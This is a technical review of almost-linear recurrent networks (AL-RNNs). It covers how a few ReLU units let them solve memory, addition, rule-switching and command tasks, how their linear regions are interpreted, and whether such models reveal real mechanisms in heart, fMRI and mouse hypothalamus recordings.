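The training loss includes a penalty that helps networks remember over long delays. Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*, introduced it for PLRNNs. In the form used for the AL-RNN it is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \tau \sum_{i=1}^{M_{\text{reg}}} \Big[ (\tilde a_i - 1)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}^2 + h_i^2 \Big] .$$

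Here $\tilde a_i$ is the weight with which unit $i$ acts on itself (for a ReLU unit, the weight that applies when it is on), and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty on a linear unit is zero, the unit keeps its value indefinitely and adds each new input to it. Small deviations from this setting make the stored value decay slowly. The penalty covers only $M_{\text{reg}}$ of the units, usually half, and leaves the others free to oscillate, switch or behave chaotically.

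Schmidt and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated neuron that fires fast spikes on top of a slow oscillation. The penalty mainly improved the slow part of the reconstructed signal. The penalised units produced this slow part, and the others produced the spikes. As $\tau$ increased, the largest eigenvalues at the networks' fixed points moved closer to 1. An ordinary penalty that pulls weights towards zero did not have this effect.

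Brenner and Koppe find slow modes in many of their tasks, though not all, but they trained their networks with a penalty that encourages slow modes. They fixed $\tau$ at 0.1 and report that other values did not change how accuracy depended on $P$. This result does not show whether the choice of $\tau$ affected the eigenvalues. A slow mode in one of these networks is therefore weak evidence that the task alone required it. The number of slow modes is more informative, because the penalty by itself would produce one for every penalised unit.

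### Adding up evidence

In the simplest task, the network classifies a film review as positive or negative from its first 128 words. Accuracy hardly depends on the number of ReLU units; Brenner and Koppe found no significant difference between networks with 0 and 100 of them ($p = 0.20$). The latent state changes mostly at words such as "worst" and "terrible", which the encoder has already made prominent.

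The trained network has one eigenvalue near 1, and all the others are much smaller. The corresponding eigenvector points almost exactly along the direction in which the latent states vary most, which accounts for 98% of their variance. So the network keeps a running total of sentiment. A few bitcodes cover almost all reviews, which mainly confirms what the accuracy at $P = 0$ already shows, that the recurrence does not need to switch.

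Classifying handwritten digits is more demanding. The network receives the 784 pixels of an image one at a time, after local filtering, and classifies the digit at the end. Linear networks already do well. As $P$ increases, accuracy improves modestly, peaks at about 98% for an intermediate $P$, and then declines. The pattern is similar for ten spoken commands.

In a network with 50 ReLU units, each digit has its own group of similar bitcodes. At the end of an image, on average about three of the 50 bits (6%) differ from their usual values for that digit. In a network with three ReLUs, the bits change mainly when an informative stroke arrives, which happens earlier for a 1 or a 4 than for a 0 or an 8.

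Brenner and Koppe infer that each digit class gets its own linear dynamics. The largest eigenvalue in every region involved is close to 1 but differs slightly between digits. These differences can matter over 784 steps, because a mode with eigenvalue 1.003 grows about tenfold while one with eigenvalue 1.001 only about doubles. In fully nonlinear networks the eigenvalues are larger and the classes spread out unevenly. For instance, the clusters for 3 and 5 become elongated and tangled.

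The shared codes are weaker evidence for this account than they appear. A linear readout can identify the digit only if the final states of different digits lie in different parts of the latent space. States of the same digit then tend to lie near each other, and nearby states mostly have the same signs. If we recorded the signs of the units in a purely linear network, each digit would probably also have its own codes, even though the signs have no effect on that network. Without this control, which would be easy to run, the modest gain in accuracy is the better evidence that the switching helps.

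### Holding a sequence through a delay

In the copy task, the network receives eight symbols, each one of four kinds, and then no input for 200 steps. After a cue, it has to reproduce the symbols in order. The training set contains only 1,000 of the $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible sequences, so memorising it does not help much.

Guessing would get 25% of the symbols right. With 50 units in total, linear networks reach 58%, networks with three ReLUs 92%, and networks with only ReLUs 39%. A single ReLU is often enough for perfect recall. The LSTM and the GRU, two standard gated networks, reach 54% and 69%.

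Brenner and Koppe examine an error-free network with one ReLU unit ($P = 1$). The unit is positive while the network takes in and recalls the symbols and negative during the delay, so one linear region corresponds to encoding and recall and the other to storage. During the delay, the state moves along a complicated oscillating path. They conclude that the sequence determines where the state enters this path, and that the network reads the sequence from where the state leaves it.

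Without any input, the same network eventually settles into a cycle of 100 steps, exactly half the delay, which passes through both regions. The information must be stored in the slow approach to this cycle, because a network that had fully settled could differ only in its phase, and 100 phases cannot distinguish 65,536 sequences. The approach stays in the storage region, so storage is a linear process, and the nonlinearity comes in at the transitions. The largest eigenvalue in the storage region is about 1.005, so even the fastest-growing mode grows by a factor of only about 2.7 in 200 steps.

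Why, then, do linear networks fail? They are in principle capable of the task. Imagine a ring of eight slots with four units each, one unit for each kind of symbol. At every step, the contents of each slot move to the next one, and a new symbol enters at slot 1. If recall starts right after the delay, each symbol is due 208 steps after it arrived. By then it has gone round the ring exactly 26 times and is back in slot 1, where the readout can find it. This takes 32 linear units. (If the cue takes an extra step, a ring of 11 slots works, because 209 is a multiple of 11.)

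The ring needs eigenvalues exactly on the unit circle, and small errors in the weights add up over the delay, so Brenner and Koppe describe linear solutions as possible but fragile. Linear networks stayed between 40% and 70% across changes in the number of units and the strength of the penalty. One ReLU therefore helps training find a good solution on this task, although a solution is possible without it.

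The fully nonlinear networks fail partly because of training. A ReLU that stays positive behaves like a linear unit, so with suitable offsets a network of 50 ReLUs could imitate the successful ones. But its loss jumps repeatedly during training, with frequent bifurcations. The best such network got 48% of the symbols right and spread its activity over hundreds of regions.

If the cue comes after a random delay, the fixed-delay solution no longer works. Successful networks still spend the delay in one region, but during recall they pass through several. The bitcode alone then identifies the current symbol in about 60% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance, so much of the information lies in the position within a region, which the bitcode leaves out.

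### Adding only the marked numbers

In the addition task, every step brings a random number $x_t$ and a mask $m_t$, which is 1 at two random times and 0 otherwise. At the end, the network has to output the sum of the two marked numbers. Here a linear network has no solution at all, and the proof is short. Its output is a fixed weighted sum of everything it received,

$$y_T = \sum_t (\alpha_t x_t + \beta_t m_t) + \gamma .$$

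The weight $\alpha_t$ depends on the time step but not on the mask. To give the right answer, it would have to be 1 when step $t$ is marked and 0 when it is not, but the same step is marked in some trials and not in others.

Linear networks reach a mean squared error of 0.15. Always guessing the average sum would give 0.17 if the numbers to be added are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the linear networks learn almost nothing. Networks with 50 units, three of them ReLUs, reach an error of 0.0003.

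One ReLU is enough for an exact solution, and Schmidt and colleagues give one with two units. For numbers between 0 and 1, a simple version is

$$z_{2,t} = x_t + m_t - 1, \qquad z_{1,t} = z_{1,t-1} + \max(0, z_{2,t-1}) .$$

An unmarked 0.7 sets unit 2 to −0.3, so its ReLU outputs 0. A marked 0.7 sets unit 2 to 0.7, which unit 1 adds to its total at the next step. Unit 2's bit is therefore 1 after marked numbers and 0 after all others. As in the two-unit gate described earlier, the two region matrices have the same eigenvalues (here 1 and 0) and differ only in the connection from unit 2 to unit 1.

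The trained networks work similarly, but their state also drifts. In a network with $P = 2$, the state moves steadily in one region for most of the trial. At each of the two marked steps, it jumps into another region, then continues on a higher path with the same slope. Networks with 10 or 50 ReLUs spread the steady movement over more regions, but they still process the marked steps in a few rarely visited regions and use no region for both.

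### Switching between rules

A linear network also has trouble when the same input requires opposite responses in different contexts. In the context task, the network receives a cue and then 100 noisy numbers as evidence. The cue determines whether the network should report the sign of the evidence or the opposite sign. In a linear network, the effects of the cue and the evidence add up in the output, so the cue cannot reverse the effect of the evidence.

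Linear networks stay at 50% accuracy however many units they have. A linear network could reach 75% by following the evidence in one context and always giving the same answer in the other. But with the usual classification loss, doing better in one context means doing worse in the other, and the loss is lowest when the output ignores both cue and evidence.

A network with one linear unit and one ReLU unit reaches 96%. In one such network that Brenner and Koppe examine, the ReLU unit is positive in the first context and mostly negative in the second. In the region where the ReLU unit is negative, the linear unit accumulates the evidence with the opposite sign, so a single linear boundary separates the two answers in both contexts.

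The same idea was applied to recordings from a rat's auditory cortex. The rat heard sounds that were high or low and came from the left or right. Under one rule it had to respond to sounds from the left, and under the other to low sounds, so the correct response to a high sound from the left was "go" under the side rule and "no-go" under the pitch rule. The network received the rule for the first 100 milliseconds of a trial, then the sound about a second later. It had to give the right answer and reproduce the spikes of the recorded neurons from the same latent state. The data came from 723 trials in which the rat chose correctly.

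The reported results for linear networks conflict. In the main text, Brenner and Koppe report that these networks perform at chance on this task. In the appendix, they report an accuracy of about 87% when the networks also model the spikes, and write that linear networks with three units often solved the task perfectly when they did not model the spikes.

A linear network cannot solve the task perfectly, at least for trials with the same timing. Changing from the pitch rule to the side rule has to push the output towards "go" for a high sound on the left and towards "no-go" for a low sound on the right. In a linear network, this change shifts the output by the same amount whatever the sound.

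The figure of 87%, by contrast, can be explained by the linear networks' strategy of answering "go" to every sound that was low or came from the left. This strategy is wrong for two of the eight combinations of rule and two-feature sound, but it always works in blocks where the sound varies only in pitch or only in side. If all blocks and sounds are equally common, it is right in 87.5% of trials.

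Networks with more ReLUs did better on both the task and the firing rates. Brenner and Koppe then measured the share of trials that, when the sound arrived, were in regions the network used under only one of the two rules. This share was 97% in networks with over 99% accuracy and 32% in unsuccessful ones. Across networks, it correlated with accuracy at 0.66. This is their best evidence for routing because it compares networks that succeed with networks that fail. Still, a network must store the rule to succeed, and states that differ by rule are likely to differ in some of their signs too.

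The generated spike trains correlated with the recorded ones at 0.36, close to the 0.37 between two random spike trains drawn from the same model. The model therefore describes these neurons about as well as their irregular firing allows. But the researchers gave the network the rule and trained it to use it, so the separation by rule is a property of the model's latent state. They did not test whether the neurons separate the rules in this way. The Max Planck Society's press release *AI benefits from measured non-linearity* (2026) goes further, saying that such models can "reveal the computational principles underlying the brain".

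### Eleven tasks in one network

If one ReLU can separate two rules, it may also be used in several tasks. Brenner and Koppe trained single networks on 11 short cognitive tasks in random order. Six of the tasks form three pairs. In the first pair, the network responds towards or away from a stimulus after a delay. The second pair is the same but without the delay. In the third, the network responds to the stimulus's category, either directly or in reverse. In the other tasks, the network compares two stimuli, attends to one of two senses, or responds only to strong stimuli.

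Linear networks solve two of the 11 tasks. A linear network can learn either task in a pair alone, but not both, for the same reason as in the context task. Adding one ReLU improves nearly all tasks at once, and the network uses the same boundary to separate the tasks in several pairs.

How many ReLUs work best depends on the amount of training data:

| Examples per task | Best results |
|---|---|
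| 20 | 1 to 8 ReLUs |
| 50 | 4 to 16 ReLUs |
| 500 | all units ReLUs, with 2 to 8 still competitive |

Brenner and Koppe's explanation is that having only a few regions forces the tasks to share dynamics, so examples of one task help with the others. To test this, they count how often the network visits each bitcode during each task and compare the distributions between tasks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions with no codes in common. With one ReLU, the two delayed-response tasks are on opposite sides of the boundary. With four or eight, tasks that require a response towards the stimulus share codes with each other, as do tasks that require a response in the opposite direction. With 64, almost no two tasks share codes.

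The pattern at small $P$ is fairly reliable, because five training runs with 20 examples per task gave similar groupings for 4 to 16 ReLUs. The loss of sharing at $P = 64$ is harder to interpret, because the divergence counts only exact matches. Two tasks whose codes agreed in 63 of 64 bits would get the same score as two tasks whose codes had nothing in common. With $2^{64}$ possible codes, exact matches become rare even when the dynamics are similar. Counting the bits that differ, as in the digit task, would be a fairer comparison. The codes show which tasks share regions in small networks, but they don't establish that large networks stop sharing dynamics, or that sharing is what saves data.

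### Commands and actions

In the last task, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into sequences of actions. One AL-RNN reads the command, and a second generates the actions, starting from the state the first one reached. Each has 128 units. Brenner and Koppe held out a random fifth of the commands for testing, so the test commands were new but of the same kinds as the training commands.

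When both networks are linear, 20% to 30% of the action sequences are entirely correct. Accuracy is higher but still unreliable with one or four ReLUs in each network, exceeds 99.9% with 32, and is about 96% with 128. The ReLUs matter more in the second network, the generator. Accuracy reaches up to 99% with a linear reader and 64 ReLUs in the generator, but stays below 80% with a linear generator and any reader.

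The codes were interpreted using a model with 128 ReLUs in the reader and only four in the generator. This model also gets over 99% right. The generator's starting state depends on the command. For shorter sequences, the first two ReLUs are usually off. Longer and more complex commands start in other regions, where commands with "and" never share a region with commands with "after". One of the four units turns positive just before the model moves to the next part of a compound command.

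The generator may not use the code's separation of "and" from "after", even though it looks like grammar. "Run and walk" and "walk after run" require exactly the same actions, so a generator could start from the same state for both. The separate codes could be left over from the reader's processing of the command's wording. The unit that changes sign between parts more plausibly helps produce the actions, because its timing fits something the generator has to do.

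### Other nonlinearities and other architectures

The advantage of a few nonlinear units doesn't depend on ReLUs. Brenner and Koppe repeated the copy and addition tasks with three other functions, always with 50 units in total. (Hardtanh is a piecewise-linear version of tanh, with a straight middle and flat ends.)

| Function | Copy, 3 nonlinear units | Copy, all 50 | Addition error, 3 nonlinear units | Addition error, all 50 |
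|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 96% | 38% | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| ReLU | 92% | 39% | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| tanh | 90% | 58% | 0.0009 | 0.0036 |
| hardtanh | 88% | 46% | 0.004 | 0.006 |

On the context task, all of them reach about 95%, whether they have three nonlinear units or 50. GELU creates no linear regions but does at least as well as ReLU, so exact regions are not the reason a network performs well, though they make it easier to read. Brenner and Koppe attribute tanh's larger errors on addition to its lack of a sharp switch, which it can only approximate by moving between its nearly straight middle and its flat ends.

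They also tried two architectures with several layers: S4, which is built from linear recurrences, and a linear transformer, which uses a simplified form of attention. They compared three versions of each, with activation functions in every layer, only after the last layer, or nowhere. The transformer with activation functions only after the last layer did best on the copy task, where it scored over 95%. On addition, it did about as well as the transformer without any, and both had about a tenth of the error of the one with activation functions in every layer. The three versions of S4 hardly differed.

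The models' good results on the addition task without activation functions seem to contradict the proof. Brenner and Koppe point out that these models have several layers and a wider view of the sequence than an ordinary recurrent network. That may explain the transformer's result, since even linear attention multiplies parts of the input with each other, so its output is not a fixed weighted sum. It does not explain S4's result, because a stack of linear layers is still linear and the proof still applies. Some other component must have supplied a nonlinearity, perhaps a normalisation step.

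### When more nonlinearity is better

Networks with few ReLUs do not always perform best. SCAN needs far more than one ReLU. With 500 examples for each of the 11 tasks, the fully nonlinear networks perform best. On the addition task, networks with a single ReLU often fail to find the solution, and the best individual network had 50 ReLUs, though the typical network with 50 was only slightly worse than the networks with few. On the digits, the LSTM scored 98.5% and an AL-RNN scored 98.2%.

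Some units in fully nonlinear networks also become linear during training. On the addition task, Brenner and Koppe found many units whose activity had moved so far from zero that their bits almost never changed. The number of ReLUs therefore overstates how much switching the network does, while the bitcodes show the actual amount. The best network with 50 ReLUs stayed mostly in a few regions, while the worst spread its activity over many.

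### Would forcing a bit change the behaviour?

Most of the mechanisms above rest on a coincidence between a region and a phase, rule or class. Such a coincidence does not show that the region causes the behaviour. To see why, add a third unit to the two-unit adder:

$$z_{3,t} = m_t .$$

If unit 3 is a ReLU unit that sends its output nowhere, so that column 3 of $W$ contains only zeros, its bit is still 1 after every marked step and 0 after every other step, exactly like the bit of unit 2. The two units are therefore indistinguishable in a record of bitcodes, even though unit 2 does the gating and unit 3 does nothing.

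We can distinguish units 2 and 3 by forcing their bits. Suppose the marked numbers are 0.7 and 0.4, so the correct answer is 1.1. If we force the bit of unit 2 to 0 just after the first marked number, the network loses that number and outputs 0.4. If we hold the bit at 1 throughout a trial of 100 steps, unit 1 also adds $x_t - 1$ for every unmarked number, and the output is about −48. Forcing the bit of unit 3 has no effect at any time.

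Brenner and Koppe report no experiment, in the main text or the appendix, in which they forced a bit or exchanged a region matrix in a trained network. Varying $P$ is a kind of intervention, but each value requires training a new network, so it shows what training can achieve with that many ReLUs rather than what one bit does in a trained network. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) mentions later uses of AL-RNNs for reconstructing changing systems and learning control policies, but no such experiment.

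An analyst could simply force bit $j$ to the opposite value for one step, which adds or subtracts exactly $w_j z_j$ in the next state, and then let the network run on. In the context task, holding the ReLU's bit at 1 after the cue for the second context should make the network answer by the first rule. In the copy network with $P = 1$, forcing the bit to 1 during the delay replaces the storage region's matrix with the encoding region's. If recall still worked, storage would not depend on the network being in the storage region. For SCAN, one could start the generator on "walk after run" from the state for "run and walk" and check whether the actions stay the same.

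The nearest published experiment is Tamura and Tanaka's reduction method, which fixes selected bits permanently at 1. It succeeds far more often with the selected bits than with others. But they measured success after retraining, which can repair damage or produce another mechanism, so the result shows which ReLUs a retrained network can do without. To learn what those ReLUs did in the original network, one would need to run it with the bits fixed before retraining.

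Researchers have done more direct tests on other recurrent networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines networks that switch at random between clusters of states. Silencing a small group of "kick-neurons" stopped the switching, but silencing neurons outside the proposed circuit did not. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes agents that usually need about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Starting them from the latent state of a solved episode reduced this to about 50. The benefit remained when the researchers randomised all but a few selected dimensions of that state, and disappeared when they randomised only those dimensions. Both experiments include a comparable change to a part that should not matter, a control that the bitcode studies lack.

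Interventions can also mislead. Forcing a bit to disagree with the sign of its unit makes the map discontinuous, and the jump $w_j z_j$ can be large far from the boundary. The network may then fail because it has reached a state it never normally visits, whatever the bit's usual role. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem in general. Activation patching, which copies part of the latent state from one run into another, can reduce the problem. In the context task, one could copy the ReLU unit's value from a trial with the other cue, so that at least this value is one the network produces.

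A single successful intervention would still be modest evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several interventions whose results agree. Restoring a state should restore the behaviour, removing the state should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. The adder suggests a simple replacement for a trained addition network, and it gives an exact numerical prediction for each forced bit.

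The intervention also has to target the right quantity. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that store a sequence and then repeat it, much as in the copy task. The researchers learned a scaling factor for each position and used these factors to change individual symbols in the stored sequence. The smallest networks distinguished the positions only by magnitude. A bitcode records the sign of each ReLU unit but not its magnitude, so forcing bits in such a network could disrupt the memory without showing how the network stores it.

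## Do the regions describe the system or only the model?

Forcing a bit in a trained network can test an explanation of that network. If the network models a heart or a brain, an explanation that is correct for the network can still be wrong about the organ.

Suppose neuron $x$ copies the activity of neuron $u$ one step later, and an experimenter records only $x$. Neuron $u$ changes slowly, with each value equal to 0.99 times the last plus noise. Successive values of $x$ are then related in the same way. No model can therefore predict the next value of $x$ from its past better than the one-unit model $x_t = 0.99\,x_{t-1}$ plus noise, even though $x$ has no connection to itself and no memory of its own.

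Given enough data, every repetition of the fit will give 0.99. The result may also look biologically sensible, if the animal remembers something for about as long as that value implies. The error shows only when someone pushes $x$. The model predicts that half of the push will remain after 69 steps, but the real neuron goes back to copying $u$ at the next step. A model can therefore agree across training runs and fit known physiology, yet still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly.

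### Agreement between training runs

Brenner and colleagues compared 20 training runs of their minimal AL-RNNs on the Lorenz and Rössler systems. The shape of the attractor within each region, the positions of the fixed points and the largest absolute eigenvalues hardly differed between runs, and the transition graphs were identical.

Ordinary PLRNNs divided the attractor differently in each run. But the comparison covered only the regions, not the fixed points or eigenvalues, so the PLRNNs may still have learned the same dynamics. This is possible because neighbouring regions of a large network can have nearly the same map.

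Some of the AL-RNNs' agreement comes from the limit on their ReLUs, because networks with no ReLUs would all have the same single region. The agreement still shows that the regions are not an accident of the random starting weights, but it can't reveal an error that all runs share, such as the 0.99 in the example above.

Brenner and colleagues also trained new networks on data from a source that really was piecewise linear, an AL-RNN with three regions. All the new networks also used three regions, and their $D_{\text{stsp}}$ averaged 3.38, close to the original's 3.14. Training can therefore recover the right number of regions when the source has them, but this does not show whether a recorded system has any.

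*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic model of the nerve impulse. It examines whether models trained on current and voltage recover the hidden states and dynamics of those equations. The fitted coordinates varied less with additional current branches, but this did not establish that the models had recovered the dynamics.

### A heartbeat in three regions

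Brenner and colleagues also trained an AL-RNN with 100 units, two of them ReLUs, on about 143 seconds of a human electrocardiogram at 70 points per second. They turned the single voltage trace into five variables by adding delayed copies of it.

The network used three of its four regions and produced a realistic, slightly irregular heartbeat. Its largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, compared with a reference value of 2.19 for the recording. Small differences therefore double about every 0.35 seconds in the model and about every 0.32 seconds by the reference value.

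One region covers the rising parts of the signal and another the falling parts. Both contain weakly unstable spirals, with largest eigenvalues of about 1.02. The third region covers the Q wave, a small dip just before the main spike of each beat, and has a largest eigenvalue of about 1.34. A deviation takes half a second to double in the first two regions but about 34 milliseconds in the third. The Q wave also had its own region in several other successful training runs.

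The Q wave appears when the septum, the wall between the heart's two main chambers, becomes electrically active. In the third region, one ReLU unit drops far below zero and then recovers. Brenner and colleagues suggest that this unit mimics the septum's activation and recovery.

The match with the Q wave is good evidence that the region marks a real event in the signal. The evidence that the unit represents the septum is much weaker, because the training data contain no separate measurement of the septum and the loss doesn't compare the ReLU units with anything. A unit that drops after a brief event and then recovers could equally be a timer that stops the next beat from starting too early. Recordings from the septum could help distinguish these two explanations by showing whether the septum recovers at the same pace as the unit.

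### Brain scans and task stages

Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. Brenner and colleagues took scans of people who performed three cognitive tasks in turn, with periods of rest and instruction. Each person's data consisted of 20 signals from different brain areas over 360 time steps.

With three ReLUs, freely running AL-RNNs often produced activity that resembled the scans. In one example, the network spent more than half its time in two regions. One contained an unstable spiral, and the other had a stable virtual fixed point inside the first region, which kept drawing the state back there. This explains how the model produces chaos, but the model has about 10,000 parameters and the recording only 7,200 numbers, so quite different networks might fit the recording equally well.

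Another model had two ReLUs and therefore four regions, as many as there were task stages (rest and instruction counted as one). It was trained to reproduce the signals and to let a decoder identify the current stage from the two ReLU units alone. Across 100 such models, ten for each of ten people, the region matched the stage at 78% of time steps on average.

In this test, Brenner and colleagues reset the model's readout units to the data every seven steps, because two ReLUs were too few to reproduce the long-term activity. The sequence of regions therefore partly follows the scans. They also matched regions to stages afterwards, choosing the assignment with the highest accuracy.

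Their formula for the decoder suggests that it helps to make the separation between stages follow the region boundaries, though they argue that it only helps to separate the stages. The formula has no constant term, so the decoder's borders between the four stages are rays from the origin in the plane of the two ReLU units. The region boundaries in that plane are the two axes, which also meet at the origin.

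Suppose the decoder divided the plane into four equal wedges, rotated randomly relative to the axes, with activity spread evenly over each. The best assignment would be right 75% of the time on average, and 50% at worst, when the rotation is 45 degrees. Real activity is less even, so this is only a rough benchmark, but 78% with a standard error of 5 points is not clearly better than the 75% average. A simple control would be to rotate the region boundaries about the origin and recalculate the accuracy. If the regions matter, accuracy should be highest when the boundaries are near their actual positions.

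### A slow mode in the hypothalamus

Studies of aggression in mice have tested the recurrent SLDS more severely. Stimulating neurons in part of the hypothalamus triggers attacks, yet few of these neurons are active specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for a signal in the whole population instead. They used calcium imaging, which makes active neurons fluoresce, and fitted a separate model to each of six male mice. Each model had seven or eight dimensions and three or four rules, the fewest that captured 90% of the variance.

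The fitting used no behaviour labels, but attacks were most likely under one rule. That rule applied for about 80 seconds at a time, while a single attack lasted about five. Its matrix had one mode with a time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than any other mode's. Activity along this mode was low when the mouse sniffed an intruder, higher when it mounted him and highest when it attacked.

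One mode that is much slower than the rest creates an approximate line attractor, along which the state slowly drifts. Nair and colleagues measure this with a score,

$$\log_2 (\tau_1 / \tau_2) ,$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants. The score is zero if they are equal and rises by one each time their ratio doubles. It was above zero in all six mice. In a neighbouring area that controls mating, the same method gave scores close to zero, so it does not find a line attractor in every recording.

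The time constant is hard to estimate, because small errors in an eigenvalue so close to 1 change it a lot. Encounters with other males also lasted only about five minutes on average, which leaves few chances to observe such a slow decay.

Across 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking ($r^2 = 0.77$). Slower dynamics may make a mouse more aggressive, but long fights also keep the neurons active for longer, which could lengthen the fitted time constant.

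Hu and colleagues re-analysed the hypothalamus recording from this study with their smooth switching model. The model gave a high probability to a band of slow points corresponding to the line attractor, so abrupt switching between rules probably did not create the line. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar slow dimension in female mice during mating. All these models, however, are based on a small sample of the neurons involved.

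### How missing neurons can create a slow mode

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, examined how such a sample can affect a model. They simulated a true line attractor and a feedforward chain, in which each group of neurons passes its activity to the next. Both networks add up an input over time. The chain holds a signal until the signal reaches the end, but it has no slow mode because all eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero.

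Qian and colleagues fitted a linear model with five latent dimensions to 5% of the neurons in each network. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. Both also scored above 6 on the measure of Nair and colleagues, which means that the slowest mode was more than 64 times slower than the next one, even in the model of the chain.

For linear networks driven by noise, Qian and colleagues also derive the connection matrix that an analyst would obtain from a very long recording. With very weak regularisation, their formula amounts to

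$$\hat A = B_{oo} + B_{oh}\, S_{ho}\, S_{oo}^{-1} .$$

Here $B_{oo}$ holds the true connections among the observed neurons, and $B_{oh}$ holds the connections from hidden neurons to observed ones. $S_{ho}$ and $S_{oo}$ are covariances, and their product $S_{ho} S_{oo}^{-1}$ gives the best linear estimate of the hidden activity from the observed activity. The fit therefore counts any hidden input that can be predicted this way as a connection between observed neurons.

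In a long chain, the first recorded neuron in the signal's path gets its input from an unrecorded neuron with very similar, slowly changing activity. The recorded neuron's own activity predicts that input very well, so the fit gives it a connection to itself with a weight close to 1. This self-connection is the false slow mode. Repeating the fit would produce the same wrong mechanism each time because the formula has only one solution.

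The comparison with the mating area shows that the method does not find a slow mode in fast activity. But the false line attractor appears when something other than a line attractor makes activity slow, so the comparison can't establish whether the line attractor in the hypothalamus is real.

The problem depends on the type of circuit. Qian and colleagues prove that if all connections are symmetric, missing neurons never make the slowest mode look slower than it is, and a true line attractor remains recognisable when only 5% of neurons are recorded. But in nonlinear networks with one-way connections, four fitting methods found stable cycles that did not exist. Giving the model extra hidden units did not remove such errors. The usual preference for few latent dimensions makes them more likely, because a small model has too few dimensions to represent a long chain and can only produce slow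 activity with a large eigenvalue. Dinc and colleagues add that very sparse sampling can distort the reconstructed latent dynamics even if the analyst knows the equations.

Knowing the anatomy can help a model recover the system's actual connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models of a simulated zebrafish in which one group of neurons drives another. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied on false recurrent activity within the driven group, much like the self-connection in the chain. A second model, given the possible connections between the groups but not their strengths, recovered both their signs and sizes. When the researchers pushed each model into an extreme state, the unconstrained model oscillated and decayed at the wrong rates, while the constrained model closely followed the simulated fish.

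### Stimulating chosen neurons

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues carried out this kind of test in living mice in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). The microscope they needed works only if the mouse's head is fixed, which prevents the mouse from fighting, so they had the mice watch other mice fight. Watching activates many of the same neurons as fighting. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow dimension did so during both.

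They fitted a recurrent SLDS to the activity of each head-fixed mouse and used it to pick five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow dimension and five to a fast one. After removing the other mice, they stimulated each group of neurons with two-second pulses of light, 20 seconds apart. The model predicts that the effects of pulses to the slow group will add up and that the effects of pulses to the fast group will fade.

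Both predictions held. In eight mice, activity along the slow dimension rose with successive pulses and did not return to its starting level between them. In seven mice, pulses to the fast group moved the state off the line, and it soon returned to nearly the same place. When the experimenters had first moved the state along the line by stimulating the slow group, it returned to the new position. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons outside both groups had no effect on either dimension.

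The copying neuron from the start of this section would have failed this test, because stimulating it has no lasting effect on its activity. The slow activity also appeared in unstimulated neurons, even after the experimenters excluded all cells within 50 micrometres of a target. The hypothalamic neurons therefore don't just copy slow activity from elsewhere, but they may still depend on a loop through another brain area, since stimulation in an intact brain activates such loops too.

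A feedforward chain is harder to exclude. If each neuron belongs to a single stage of the chain, neurons near the end would show the most slowly changing activity. An analyst would probably stimulate those neurons, but a pulse there would fade quickly, so the lasting response counts against such a chain. If each neuron takes part in many stages, however, a pulse also excites early stages and can travel a long way. Qian and colleagues leave open how precise the stimulation must be to tell the two mechanisms apart.

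Vinograd and colleagues also stimulated single neurons and measured how strongly others responded. Across eight mice, stronger links among the slow neurons correlated with a longer time constant in the fitted model ($r^2 = 0.87$ after the third pulse, 0.59 after the first). The time constant came from activity recorded while the mice watched a fight, and the links were measured by stimulation afterwards, so the correlation is an independent check on a number read from a matrix, though in a small sample. The links did not predict how fast activity rose during the fight, which suggests that the rise depends on external input.

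The fitted matrix does not show what makes the mode slow. In the researchers' simulations of spiking neurons, fast synapses could not reproduce the observed time constants at the measured density of connections, but signals lasting about 20 seconds, combined with fast inhibition, could. Vinograd and colleagues cite a follow-up study that fits an explanation based on slow signals. In that study, the line attractor and aggression both depended on receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin or vasopressin.

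The experiment supports the model as a description of the neural activity. But stimulation caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the head-fixed mice, so the experiment doesn't show that moving the state along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

### The same dynamics in different coordinates

A correct prediction does not make every number in the model meaningful. Consider the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

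in which unit 2 appears to drive unit 1 with a weight of 0.4. Now describe the same states by the sum $u = z_1 + z_2$ and by $v = z_2$. At each step, $u$ becomes $0.9u$ and $v$ becomes $0.5v$, with no connection between them. As with any change of latent coordinates, the eigenvalues and the predicted recordings stay the same.

Time constants and the line attractor score therefore do not depend on the coordinates, but single connections and the readout weights that link neurons to latent dimensions do. An experimenter who uses these weights to choose neurons needs to fix the coordinates first, for instance by using the eigenvectors.

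The ReLUs and the direct readout of an AL-RNN rule out most changes of coordinates, but each ReLU unit can still be rescaled by any positive factor. For example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten makes its values ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten keeps the network's output the same. Brenner and colleagues took the unusually large weights of the ReLU units in their fMRI model as a sign of the units' importance, but the size of the weights alone can't establish that.

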